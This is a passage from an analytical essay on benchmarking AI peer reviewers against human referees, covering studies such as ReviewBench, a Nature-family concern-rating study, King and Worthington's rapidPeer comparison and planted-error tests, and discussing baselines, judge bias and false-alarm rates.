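*ReviewBench*, Reviewer3's own study, is a partial exception. It compares human reviewers, Reviewer3 and two general-purpose language models on 145,021 comments about papers in computer science, social science and life science. Reviewer3 more often made consequential comments, which the study defines as those that could undermine a paper's major claims. But among critical comments alone, human reviewers had the highest share of consequential ones on more papers than any AI system did, even though their average was lower.

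Human reviewers can lead on more papers than any AI system and still have a lower average, because their scores varied so much, with many near 0% and many near 100%. Suppose humans score 100% on four of ten papers and zero on the other six, while three AI systems each score around 60% and each lead on two of those six. Humans then lead on the most papers, but their average is only 40%. A maker who wanted its AI system to clearly beat humans could have published only the averages.

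King and Worthington also reported a result they had not wanted. They run a service that pays human reviewers, and King told Times Higher Education that they had expected to find good justification for human reviewing. They are therefore less likely to have chosen a test to produce that result, although their AI judge could still have been biased.

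## What human reviewers add to the comparison

Human reviews give a benchmark a reference point outside the AI systems it ranks. AI opponents change as their makers release new versions, but archived human reviews stay the same, so an organiser can test next year's AI reviewer against them and compare the result with this year's.

Human reviews make a bad judge or scoring rule easier to notice. In LitReview Arena, for example, the AI judge's error was noticed only because the test included human drafts. People also find problems that every AI system in a test misses.

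### Forty-five scientists rate the reviews of 82 papers

The study behind PeerReview Bench compared human and AI reviews one concern at a time. Kim and colleagues chose 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals, 73 of them from Nature Communications. The journals had published the referees' reports, and the papers' authors had posted their manuscripts online before review, so AI systems could read the same version as the referees.

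GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each reviewed the papers as agents that could open files, run programs and search the web. The researchers blocked the publishers' websites so that the models could not look up the published articles or their reviews. AI reviews were limited to five concerns each and averaged 4.2, while human reviews had no limit and averaged 8.8.

The judges, 45 scientists from the papers' subfields, spent 469 hours rating 2,960 concerns. For each concern, a scientist first decided whether it was correct. If it was, they rated its significance from 0 to 2, and if it was at least marginally significant, they decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. They also named the best and worst human reviews of each paper. A second scientist repeated the work for 27 papers, which brought the total to 109 sets of judgements. Each set took an average of 4.3 hours.

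In the results below, a concern passes all three tests if it is correct, has the highest level of significance and comes with enough evidence.

| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Passes all three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
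| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong about twice as often as the top-rated human, but their correct concerns were more significant. For GPT-5.2, the gain in significance and evidence outweighed the extra errors, and its lead over the top-rated human in the last column, about 12 percentage points, is larger than chance would explain. Claude and Gemini's smaller leads could be due to chance.

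Kim and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they write in their abstract that all three AI reviewers exceeded the lowest-rated human on every dimension. Gemini scored just below that human on evidence, and none of the AI reviewers' leads in correctness was statistically significant.

### The best referee and the worst referee

The scientists also said which AI reviews matched or exceeded the best and worst human reviews of each paper in overall quality. The last row of this table is a calculation, not a result from the study.

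| Reviewer | Matched or beat the best human review | Matched or beat the worst human review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48.6% | 73.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.1% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 30.3% | 59.6% |
| An ordinary fourth referee (expected) | 25% | 75% |

(In the text of the paper, the figures for Claude and Gemini are the other way round. These come from its table.)

The two columns give win rates against the best and the worst of three human referees, not against a typical one. If four referees are equally good, each has a one in four chance of writing the best review and the same chance of writing the worst. A fourth referee as good as the other three would therefore beat the best of them 25% of the time and the worst of them 75% of the time.

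By that standard, GPT-5.2 ranked first about twice as often as an ordinary referee would, but it fell below the worst human review in 26.6% of judgements, about as often as an ordinary referee would. Claude's results are not clearly different from an ordinary referee's. Gemini fell below the worst human review in 40% of judgements, more often than chance would explain. These comparisons slightly overstate how well the AI systems did, because ties count in their favour and some papers had fewer than three human reviews, which makes the best of them easier to beat.

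The result also depends on the scoring rule. With repeated ratings included, 259 of GPT-5.2's 442 concerns (59%) passed all three tests, compared with 544 of the top-rated humans' 1,139 (48%). GPT-5.2 leads by share, but the humans lead by more than two to one by count. Neither rule matches the scientists' overall judgements, which were almost evenly split. GPT-5.2's limit of five concerns explains much of the humans' lead by count. A comparison among only AI reviewers with the same limit would not have revealed this effect.

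### Sixteen weaknesses that people noticed

The scientists also commented on the reviews in their own words. They identified concrete weaknesses of the AI reviewers in 260 comments, which Kim and colleagues sorted into 16 categories. The five largest categories cover 189 of the comments.

| Weakness | Comments |
|---|---|
| Does not know what the field treats as normal practice | 54 |
| Makes demands that are too harsh or outside the paper's scope | 46 |
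| Says something is missing when the paper contains it | 37 |
| Repeats what the other AI reviewers have raised | 28 |
| Is vague or long-winded, with no clear request | 24 |

As an example of the first weakness, GPT-5.2 objected that a particle physics paper from CERN lacked the detail an outsider would need to reproduce the analysis. The expert agreed that the detail was missing but called the criticism irrelevant, because research groups at CERN keep such material internally and nobody expects them to publish it with each paper.

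Even if an AI judge had the paper, it could misjudge a complaint about a missing detail that the field doesn't expect papers to report. Unless it knew the field's conventions, it could confirm that the detail was missing and accept the criticism as valid. If both AI reviewers in a match raise such concerns, neither is at a disadvantage.

The third weakness is easier to check. Claude criticised a study of air pollution for not correcting a known bias in its climate models, but the paper described the correction in an equation and eight lines of text. A judge that searched the manuscript carefully would find this description.

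Another 132 comments praised the AI reviewers. The scientists most often mentioned their statistical rigour (45 comments) and their inspection of the authors' code (28). One expert was impressed that GPT-5.2 had read the code, and admitted to not doing so regularly because it would take too long.

### Why overlap between AI reviewers matters

Two AI reviewers of the same paper are more likely to raise the same concerns than two human reviewers, or one of each. Kim and colleagues paired every concern in one review with every concern in another review of the same paper, and had GPT-5.4 judge whether both made the same criticism of the same part of the paper. After correcting for the judge's error rates, they found a match in about 21% of the pairs from two AI reviewers, 3% of those from two human reviewers and 5% of those from one of each.

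The gap between 21% for AI reviewers and 3% for human reviewers is partly due to AI reviews listing fewer concerns, an average of 4.2 compared with 8.8. If two reviews contain the same n concerns, only n of the n² pairs match, so the share of matching pairs is 1/n. Identical reviews would score 25% if they had four concerns each and 11% if they had nine. Multiplying each share by the average number of concerns gives a rough correction. On average, a concern from one AI reviewer has about 0.88 matches in another AI review (0.209 × 4.2), and a concern from one human reviewer has about 0.30 matches in another human review (0.034 × 8.8). On this measure, AI reviewers overlap about three times as much as human reviewers, instead of six or seven times.

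The human figure is also uncertain. The judge wrongly matched 3.2% of unrelated pairs in a calibration set of only 164 pairs. If 3% of human pairs truly match, about half of the judge's matches would be false, so a small calibration error would change the corrected figure a lot. The AI reviewers' shared prompt, tools and five-concern limit may also have increased their overlap, so commercial systems with different scaffolds might overlap less.

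A benchmark that counts residual concerns leaves out those that both reviewers raise, which are most of the concerns when both reviewers are AIs. If each raises four concerns and three are the same, the result depends on the one concern each has left. A judge's mistake about either of these can change the winner.

A more serious problem is that the three AI reviewers together raised only 59% of the human concerns that passed all three tests. If the benchmark had included only those three systems, the other 41% would not have affected any score. The limit of five concerns is again part of the reason they missed these concerns. The AI reviewers commented on the same part of the paper as 83% of all human concerns, but made the same criticism in only 46% of cases.

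Human reviewers miss things too. About 26% of the AI reviewers' concerns had no counterpart in any human review, and the experts judged 82% of those correct. Scoring the AI reviewers only against human reviews would therefore have wrongly penalised about 21% of their concerns. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026), a study of 20 computer architecture papers, also found that AI reviews covered a significant fraction of the issues human reviewers raised and added others.

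AI reviewers can share a blind spot in their ratings as well as in their criticisms. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 rate 300 submissions to the ICLR conference, of which a third had been accepted for talks, a third only for posters, and a third rejected. All three models rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but none distinguished talks from posters. Each model's median rating was the same for both groups, while the median human rating was 6.5 for talks and 5.33 for posters.

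The human reviewers had two advantages in that test. The conference used their ratings to choose the talks, and Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez averaged several human ratings per paper but used only one from each model. Still, all three models rated talks and posters as equally good, so comparing the models only with each other would have given no reason to investigate further.

### King and Worthington's test

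*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI reviews with human reviews that were probably better than usual. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, King and Worthington's service that pays experts to review drafts before submission to a journal. According to Times Higher Education, the drafts dated from 2019 to 2026 and included both statistical and purely qualitative work.

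The AI judge, GPT-5.5, chose the AI review in all 134 pairs, and the three former editors chose it 87% of the time. The editors saw only ten pairs, so the 87% must combine their separate judgements. If each editor judged all ten pairs, 87% would mean that 26 of 30 judgements favoured the AI review.

If the 30 judgements were independent, 26 in favour of the AI reviews would give a 95% interval of 70% to 95%. But three editors judging the same pair are likely to agree, because one review may be plainly better. With a correlation of 0.5 within pairs, the 30 judgements carry as much information as 15 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 62% to 96%. The editors' preference for the AI reviews is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

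GPT-5.5, the AI judge, chose the AI review in 100% of pairs. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because a judge that always chose the AI review without reading either one would get the same result. To trust the judge, a reader would need to see it choose the human review when that review was better. The editors preferred the human review in only about four judgements, and GPT-5.5 chose the AI review in all of those pairs.

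Musgrave's more basic objection is that the judges did not have the papers. They could assess whether a review was clear, detailed and well organised, but not whether its criticisms were true. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that this matters, because correctness was the one test on which all three of their AI reviewers did worse than the top-rated human. A judge without the paper cannot detect most errors of that kind. For example, an AI reviewer could wrongly claim that a paper omitted a calibration step, and the judge would see what looked like a careful reading.

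Musgrave also notes that the study had no placebo test to separate the effect of a review's style from that of its substance. In such a test, a language model could rewrite each human review in the style of an AI review, keeping the same criticisms, and researchers could measure how often judges preferred the rewrite to the original. The reviews also had to satisfy a fixed set of criteria, but Musgrave thinks the best human referees concentrate on the few points that matter most.

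Other commentators are similarly divided. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, calls the methodology flawed. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, accepts the study as a limited demonstration that AI reviews can improve papers. But he argues that publication decisions still need an accountable editor and human reviewers the editor trusts.

Some evidence also supports King and Worthington. The experts in the Nature-family study judged papers in their own subfields and rated every concern for correctness, and they still found GPT-5.2's reviews about as good as the best human ones. Musgrave also asked Claude Opus 5.5 to review King and Worthington's paper and found the model's criticisms rapid and pointed, which supports the paper's conclusion but undermines its method.

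Editors had described rapidPeer's reviews as among the best they had seen. King and Worthington cite two earlier studies that compared AI reviews with ordinary human reviews and got opposite results. Rajakumar and colleagues found that the human reports on 119 BMJ Open articles contained more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT's. Zancanaro and colleagues had two editors rate reviews of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal without knowing which were AI-written. The editors rated Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human reviewers on five of seven criteria.

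### When the average human reviewer is not typical

*ReviewBench* covers 1,000 papers from ICLR, 1,000 from the life science journal eLife and 142 from Nature Human Behaviour. AI reviews were more structured than human reviews and dealt more directly with the papers' main claims. The share of each human reviewer's criticism that was consequential clustered near 0% and near 100%, so the human average describes few individual reviewers.

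Suppose half the available referees would score 90% on such a measure and half would score 10%, while an AI reviewer scores 60% on every paper. The human average is 50%, so an editor who picks referees at random would do better with the AI reviewer, but an editor who knows which referees are good would do better with the 90% referees. A benchmark that publishes only the human average would not show this difference.

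The two peaks may partly reflect short reviews. A reviewer who makes one critical comment can score only 0% or 100%, and one who makes two can score only 0%, 50% or 100%. An organiser would need several reviews from each reviewer to find out how much reviewers really differ.

*ReviewBench* also found that human reviewers wrote more about a paper's contribution and clarity, while AI reviewers wrote more about whether its claims were valid, sufficiently supported and transparent. A scoring rule based only on threats to the main claims would give human reviewers little credit for explaining why a correct paper adds nothing new.

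### Objections to using human reviewers as a baseline

Human reviewers often disagree, so they may seem useless as a standard. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments at the NeurIPS conference, in 2014 and 2021, in which two committees separately reviewed about a tenth of the submissions. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other had accepted. In the Nature-family study, one referee raised only about 26% of the concerns that another had raised about the same paper.

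Disagreement among human reviewers makes it hard to use their reviews as an answer key, but the reviews can still serve as a baseline. A benchmark can test whether an AI reviewer differs from human reviewers more than they differ from each other. In the study of Nature-family papers, one AI reviewer raised about 27% of a referee's concerns, almost the same share as another referee did.

*Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* applies this idea to The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions expert evaluations of influential research and publishes them even when they are highly critical. The project measures how closely AI ratings agree with human ones, and compares this with how closely human evaluators agree with each other. The strongest models agreed with the human evaluators almost as closely as the evaluators agreed with each other, although the models' ratings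 tended to be less extreme.

An AI system's correlation with human ratings can be compared fairly with a human evaluator's only if both are measured against the same number of people. Suppose any two human evaluators' ratings have a correlation of 0.5 and the same spread. One evaluator's correlation with the average of two others would then be 0.5 / √0.75, or about 0.58, because averaging removes some of the noise. An AI system with a correlation of 0.58 with that average would be doing as well as one human evaluator, but it would seem to be doing better if its result were compared with 0.5.

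The human judges also disagree with each other. In the Nature-family study, when two scientists rated the same concern, they gave the same verdict on its correctness 85.8% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.28. These figures imply that chance alone would produce about 80% agreement, which is high because the scientists rated most concerns correct. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which is less affected by such lopsided verdicts and gives 0.82. The scientists agreed on significance only 59.9% of the time. Small differences between reviewers in that study therefore call for caution.

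Even the top-rated human reviewers were wrong in about 8% of their concerns, and the lowest-rated in about 21%. This is a reason to have experts check every concern, whoever raised it. These error rates also help readers interpret an AI reviewer's error rate. An AI reviewer that is wrong in 14% of its concerns falls between the top-rated and lowest-rated human reviewers, even though it looks poor against a perfect standard.

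A third objection is that referees have little time. *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026) argues that most reviewers have no incentive to look closely at anything beyond the text of the paper, and limited attention even when they do. This shortage of time belongs in a test of whether an AI reviewer can do a referee's job, because real referees work under it, but a test of whether an AI reviewer understands papers better than an expert should use experts who aren't rushed. King and Worthington's test is less open to this objection, since rapidPeer paid its reviewers well.

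Referees may also stop early on purpose. According to GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, human reviewers in a 2008 experiment found 27% of planted errors, far fewer than recent language models found in the same papers. But nobody had asked the reviewers to list every error, and many may have stopped once they found one bad enough to reject the paper. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, called the comparison a little unfair because a language model will not stop looking.

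### Archived reviews and commissioned reviews

Archived reviews cost little to obtain, and referees wrote them for real decisions without knowing that anyone would compare them with AI reviews. But the referees' task differed from the AI system's. A journal referee writes partly to help an editor decide, and may mention two decisive flaws and ignore typos. Archives also cover a narrow range of papers. The Nature-family study included only manuscripts that the journals eventually published, so its results may not apply to weaker ones.

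An AI system may have learned about an archived paper during training, including how other scientists received it. Blocking websites does not remove that knowledge. In the Nature-family study, nine of the scientists' comments concerned AI reviewers citing evidence from after the manuscript appeared, which the original referees could not have known. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez reduced the risk by choosing models whose training data ended before the conference's submission period and by turning off web search.

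Commissioned reviews avoid most of these problems. The organiser can use new manuscripts, give people and AI systems the same instructions and the same limit on the number of concerns, and record how long each person spends. But the results then describe what experts can do when paid for the task, which may be better than what a journal normally gets. The reviewers may also work harder because they know they are in a study.

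### Matching the baseline to the claim

Testing whether AI reviewers can replace a whole panel requires a different baseline from testing whether one can replace a single referee. Three AI reviewers might each match an average referee and still be a poor substitute for three people, because they repeat one another. To test whether they can replace a panel, an organiser has to combine the concerns raised by all the AI reviewers and compare them with the combined concerns of a human panel.

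An organiser can test whether AI reviews help referees by giving the AI report to some panels and not to others, without comparing the AI's reviews with the referees' own. Gans (2026), in *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review*, suggests that journals randomly vary who receives the AI assessment and then compare how much the reviewers disagree, which does not require knowing a manuscript's true quality. Disagreement alone would not show whether the reviews had improved, since reviewers who all copied the same AI report would agree perfectly.

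| Claim about an AI reviewer | Baseline that fits |
|---|---|
| It is better than another AI reviewer | No human baseline needed |
| It is as good as a typical referee | One referee chosen at random for each paper |
| It is as good as the best referee | The best of several human reviews, with the expected result for an ordinary referee stated beside it |
| Several AI reviews can replace a panel | The pooled concerns of a human panel of the same size |
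| It finds more errors than experts can | Experts commissioned to list every error, with enough time |
| It improves reviews when referees use it | Similar panels that do not receive the AI report |
| It helps authors before submission | Comments from colleagues or paid reviewers on the same drafts |

King and Worthington's baseline fits the last row best, because rapidPeer's reviewers were advising authors on drafts. The judges would still need the papers, and the authors would still have to say which criticisms they used.

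## Tests with errors known in advance

The judge in a head-to-head benchmark has to work out which criticisms are right. If the organiser already knows of an error in the paper, the judge only has to check whether each review mentions it, which is much easier. The organiser can insert an error into a sound passage or use a published paper with an established error.

### Detections and false alarms

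Suppose a paper says its researchers randomly assigned patients to treatments. The organiser changes this to say that doctors chose each patient's treatment, records the change, and gives the altered paper to every reviewer. A reviewer is credited with detecting the error if it criticises how patients were assigned.

A reviewer that criticised every passage would detect nearly every planted error, so the organiser also needs to run each reviewer on the original text. Suppose the organiser alters 100 passages. Reviewer X criticises 80 of the altered passages and 10 of the originals, while Y criticises 90 of the altered passages and 60 of the originals. Y has the higher recall, but it criticises most of these passages whether or not they contain a planted error. The alterations raise X's rate of criticism by 70 percentage points and Y's by only 30. Zhang and colleagues used this kind of paired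 test on EquiReview-R.

People agree more closely on whether a review mentions a known error than on how good the review is. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), a trial at the medical journal BMJ, two researchers counted the planted errors that each review mentioned, and two editors rated its quality. Agreement was 0.91 between the researchers' counts and 0.65 between the editors' ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement.

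### Errors planted in 74 papers

Nguyen and colleagues, whose research group built OpenAIReview, planted errors in 74 papers from eight fields, including econometrics, genomics and particle physics. They used four kinds of error: surface errors visible within a single equation, such as a flipped sign or a changed subscript; false claims; faulty reasoning, such as a proof that omits a case; and flawed experiments, such as an analysis that reverses cause and effect.

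To plant the errors, a program first listed passages that could be changed to contain one. Gemini 3 Flash chose some of them, rewrote them and explained why each new version was wrong. The program discarded rewrites that changed nothing, overlapped with others or broke the document's formatting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then removed those that looked like typos or were not errors, such as a new value that still satisfied the paper's assumptions. The researchers checked 40 of the remaining rewrites by hand and judged 33 to be genuine errors, two not to be errors and five to be ambiguous.

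A comment counted as a detection only if it quoted the altered text, at least approximately, and its explanation described the planted error. Gemini 3 Flash rated how well the explanation matched the error on a scale from 1 to 5, and a rating of at least 3 was enough. The quotation requirement may disadvantage some systems, because a comment that described the error correctly but quoted a different passage did not count.

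To limit costs, the researchers ran the two most expensive models on only 24 of the papers. These are the recall figures for that subset:

| Language model | Single prompt | coarse | OpenAIReview |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59.8% | Not run | 71.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.3% | Not run | 68.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 31.0% | 20.7% | 55.8% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 31.4% | 12.8% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31.4% | 18.2% | 45.4% |
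| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 14.7% | 12.3% | 33.0% |

Reviewer3, whose makers do not disclose which model it runs on, found 26.5% of the errors. Reviewer3 and coarse write shorter reviews than OpenAIReview, which puts them at a disadvantage when only recall counts.

The language model matters more here than the scaffold. OpenAIReview's scaffold raised a model's result by 12 to 25 percentage points over a single prompt, but GPT-5.5 with a single prompt still found more errors than OpenAIReview did with any of the four cheaper models.

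OpenAIReview keeps a running summary of a manuscript's definitions and claims as it reads, which should help it catch errors that conflict with something many pages earlier. The results are consistent with this. It raised GPT-5.5's recall from 67.0% to 85.2% for flawed experiments and from 67.0% to 83.3% for false claims, but only from 45.8% to 47.3% for surface errors. The gain for faulty reasoning is less certain, because it is ten points in the paper's table but more than 30 in its introduction.

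Different models missed different errors. When the researchers pooled the errors OpenAIReview found with each of the six models, recall rose to 83.3%, 11.7 points above GPT-5.5 alone (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 15.1). Pooling can never lower recall, and each extra model adds its false alarms, which the test did not count.

The true maximum score is probably below 100%. If the 40 errors checked by hand are typical, a perfect reviewer that ignored every doubtful one would score only 82.5%, which would make OpenAIReview's 71.6% better than it looks.

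The results for planted errors include no human reviewers, so they do not show whether a specialist would have missed fewer.

### Whether weaker papers get more comments

Nguyen and colleagues' other test measures how often a system makes more comments on the weaker of two papers, and it needs no planted errors. They took papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS in 2021 and 2022 and used four standards to form groups of 30 stronger and 30 weaker papers. The first standard compared the most-cited papers with rejected papers that never appeared elsewhere. The second compared papers that a conference had selected for awards or talks with rejected ones. The third used reviewers' scores, and the fourth combined several of these signals.

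A tie counted as half, so a system that commented at random would score 50%. OpenAIReview scored 83.0% with GPT-5.5, averaging 22 comments on weaker papers and 16 on stronger ones. A single prompt to DeepSeek scored 80% with fewer than four comments per paper.

A system can do well on this test with comments that are wrong, as long as it makes more of them on weaker papers. The score also depends on how quality is defined. OpenAIReview on GPT-5.5 scored 94% when quality was defined by reviewers' scores, but 66% when it was defined by conference decisions, with a confidence interval of 40% to 89% that includes chance.

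The researchers chose old papers so that citations had time to build up, but this also means the models are more likely to have learned in training how people received those papers. A model that recognises a famous paper may find less to criticise in it.

### Clinical trials altered for 607 human reviewers

One planted-error test from medicine was first given to human reviewers. Schroter and colleagues chose three published reports of randomised trials about ways to organise clinical work. They removed the authors' names, changed the titles and put nine major and five minor errors into each report. They mainly wanted to find out whether training improves reviewing. The reviewers were unpaid, had three weeks for each paper and knew that the papers were part of a study.

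In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), 607 BMJ reviewers found on average 2.58 (29%) of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 (30%) in the second and 3.0 (33%) in the third. Training helped a little, according to the 2004 report. The two trained groups found 3.14 and 2.96 major errors in the second paper and the untrained group found 2.13, but the benefit was no longer clear six months later.

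The 2026 preprint *Large language models detect methodological errors that human peer review misses in clinical trials*, from a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California, extended the experiment to 15 language models. None was specially trained to review medical papers. According to the Polish news site Interia, Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the planted errors, GPT-6.1 Sol 94% and GPT-6 Luna 86%. The weakest model found more than half. The models' average review times ranged from 1.4 to 16.3 minutes.

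Interia reports a human result of 27%, slightly below all three averages from 2008, perhaps because the preprint counted the errors differently. Either way, the gap is far larger than chance would explain.

Part of the gap comes from comparing a model with one reviewer when journals usually consult several. If each of three reviewers independently found 29% of the errors, together they would find 64% (1 − 0.71³). The real figure would be lower, because people tend to notice the same things. In all three papers, reviewers found biased randomisation, a fault in how the trial assigned its participants, more often than any other error. The models also benefited from newer clinical trial guidelines, some of which researchers did not yet widely follow in 2008.

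### Whether the human reviewers stopped early

Nihar Shah's objection to the comparison was that a language model keeps looking for errors after a person would have stopped. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, gave an example of a person stopping in a letter to Times Higher Education about a paper with planted errors that she had unknowingly reviewed for the BMJ. She told the journal that the paper would probably never be publishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered to look for more, but the editors never asked her to. She mentions eight errors and 300 reviewers, so her letter seems to concern an earlier experiment, but the reviewers in the later one had the same reason to stop.

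A reviewer who has a 50% chance of noticing each of nine errors, but stops after reporting three, would report 2.9 on average, close to what Schroter and colleagues observed. A reviewer who notices all nine and also stops after three would report three. The averages alone therefore don't show whether reviewers notice only a third of the errors or notice them all and stop early.

Stopping early seems to be only part of the explanation. *Keep calm and carry on*, a paper on the failings of academic publishing, reports that the number of errors found in the first paper had a standard deviation of 1.9. If every reviewer had stopped at three or fewer, the standard deviation could not have been above 1.5, so some must have continued past three.

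The stronger evidence comes from reviewers who did not recommend rejection. They had not decided that the paper was beyond saving, so they had no reason to stop early, yet they found fewer errors than those who did recommend rejection. Fewer than 40% of them noticed the biased randomisation, compared with more than 60% of the others. They may have been less careful reviewers, so we can infer little from their results about what the others would have found with more time. But the results do show that many reviewers missed serious errors without stopping early.

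### The 58 newer trials

The answers might also have been in the language models' training data. According to the 2004 report, the altered papers and descriptions of their errors were on the BMJ's website, where anyone collecting such data could have found them.

To check whether the models were relying on memory, Rust's team repeated the test without internet access on 58 clinical trials published in 2026, most of them after the models' training had ended. Detection reached 99%, according to Interia, so memory is unlikely to explain the 96% on the older papers. No human reviewers are reported for the newer trials, so the comparison with people rests on the three papers from the BMJ experiment.

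The models also reported faults in 14% to 29% of cases in which nobody had planted an error. These false alarms matter more when errors are rare. Suppose one trial report in ten has a particular flaw, and a model flags 96% of the flawed reports and 14% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 reports, it flags 96 flawed ones and 126 sound ones, so only 43% of its warnings are right. With a false-alarm rate of 29%, only 27% are right.

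Those rates may overstate the false alarms, because an unaltered paper can have its own faults. The models criticised papers from leading medical journals, most often for conclusions that went beyond the results. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to look for mistakes in published AI papers. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* describes what appears to be the same study, which found an average of 3.8 objective errors per paper at NeurIPS in 2021 and 5.9 in 2025. At the 2025 rate, an organiser who treated every criticism of an unaltered paper as a false alarm would penalise an accurate reviewer about six times per paper.

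Nguyen and colleagues did not measure precision because they could not tell correct criticisms of older errors from invented ones without asking experts to check each comment.

### Ten problems in one economics paper

Michael Wiebe, who sells none of the systems, ran a small test with real errors. He had written a critical comment on a 2021 paper by Moretti about whether inventors in larger clusters produce more patents. For *Can AI do replications?*, he gave the paper and its code to GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Refine, and graded each out of ten on the ten problems he had found.

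| Problem in the paper | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time lags that can skip years | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| An invalid study of inventors who move | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Data not sorted by city | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Mistakes in measuring citations | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Terms missing from a regression | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Gaps in the data filled incorrectly | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Cluster size not updated for longer periods | 3 | 3 | 0 |
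| Mistakes in measuring cluster size and quality | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Team size wrongly treated as a confounder | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Data cleaning that gives different results each time | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Average | 5.8 | 5.9 | 2.3 |

All three systems found the sorting error. The code was supposed to subtract each city's previous value from its current one, but the data wasn't sorted by city, so it sometimes subtracted one city's value from another's. GPT-5.2 concluded that the resulting estimate could not be interpreted.

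Refine's low average may partly reflect how it was tested. Wiebe ran a separate GPT session for each problem, which focused the model on one result at a time. Refine takes no instructions, so it had to review the whole paper and its code at once, and its makers did not design it to check code. It scored zero on five of the ten problems because it did not raise the issue. On the other five it averaged 4.6, compared with 5.6 for GPT-5.2 and 7.0 for GPT-5.4.

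The GPT scores are noisy too. GPT-5.2 missed a regression error that it had found in earlier attempts. Taking the better GPT score on each problem gives an average of 7.2, another sign that models can catch errors that others miss. Wiebe graded the answers himself, knowing which system had written each one, and did not test for false alarms. He suggests testing for them by asking about correct results in the paper.

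Refine's win rate of about 90% in its own benchmark and its score of 2.3 out of ten here can both be accurate. The benchmark counted everything in a review that a judge accepted, while Wiebe's test checked for ten specific problems, many of them in the code. Wiebe's test is more useful than the win rate to an economist who wants to know whether a paper's code matches its text.

### Other sources of known errors

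Corrections and retractions are a source of confirmed errors. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) introduced SPOT, a set of 83 published papers with 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The researchers confirmed the errors with the papers' authors and human annotators. No model they tested scored above about 21%. Those models are now old, so the figure does not describe current ones, but it suggests that real errors can be harder to find than planted ones.

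The original referees cannot serve as a fair human baseline on errors in published papers. They either missed these errors or failed to get them corrected, so their measured recall would be close to zero however many other errors they had caught. An organiser who wants a human baseline has to give the papers to new reviewers who do not know about the corrections.

CoCoReviewBench, the benchmark of 3,900 machine learning papers, uses human criticism as its reference but first filters out unreliable reviews. This makes the reference more trustworthy than unfiltered reviews, and it can include flaws that would be hard to plant, such as a missing comparison with earlier work. But filtering cannot add problems that every referee missed.

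DashBench, a benchmark from the delivery company DoorDash, replays past code changes. If a change caused a fault that a programmer later repaired, the repair shows what a reviewer should have noticed.

### How planted errors differ from real ones

A planted error can contradict the rest of the paper. If an organiser changes a sample size from 200 to 20 in the methods section but not in the tables, a reviewer can find the error by comparing the numbers, without knowing statistics. A researcher who used a sample of 20 would have written 20 everywhere. Real errors tend to be consistent with the rest of the paper because the author believed them, and they may involve something the paper never mentions.

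Errors written by a language model may be easy for language models to notice. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that this could inflate recall in their test. They checked 40 planted errors and found that most were genuine mistakes, but this doesn't show that the errors resemble those researchers make. People planted the errors in the BMJ experiment, which avoids this problem, but nine major errors in one paper is far from normal. Schroter and colleagues note that the journal's reviewers would not usually receive such poor papers.

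### What a detection rate measures

Unlike a win rate, a detection rate can reveal a weakness that every system in a test shares. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, for example, even the best system missed more than half of the surface errors. An organiser can also reuse the altered papers to test later systems, as long as nobody has published the answers.

These tests are a much weaker measure of judgement. Like a count of concerns, Nguyen and colleagues' recall figure gives every error the same weight. Greenhalgh complained that the BMJ treated reviewing as a technical task of spotting errors, when it also involves interpretation. A referee who identifies only the one flaw that makes a study worthless would score one out of nine.

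Planted errors also don't test whether a reviewer can recognise new or important work. Nguyen and colleagues compared AI comments with human reviews of 70 conference papers. People wrote 39% of all the comments but 80% of those about the paper as a whole, such as complaints that an idea was not new. An organiser could test judgements of novelty in a limited way, by deleting a paper's references to earlier work with the same result and seeing which reviewers notice. Judgements of importance can't be tested this way, because altering a sentence doesn't make a correct and original result unimportant.

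## A study design that would support the claim

The evidence that a maker needs depends on which of three claims it wants to make.

| Claim | Least evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "Better than rival tools" | Matches against each named rival on the same new papers, with experts judging at least a random sample of the matches |
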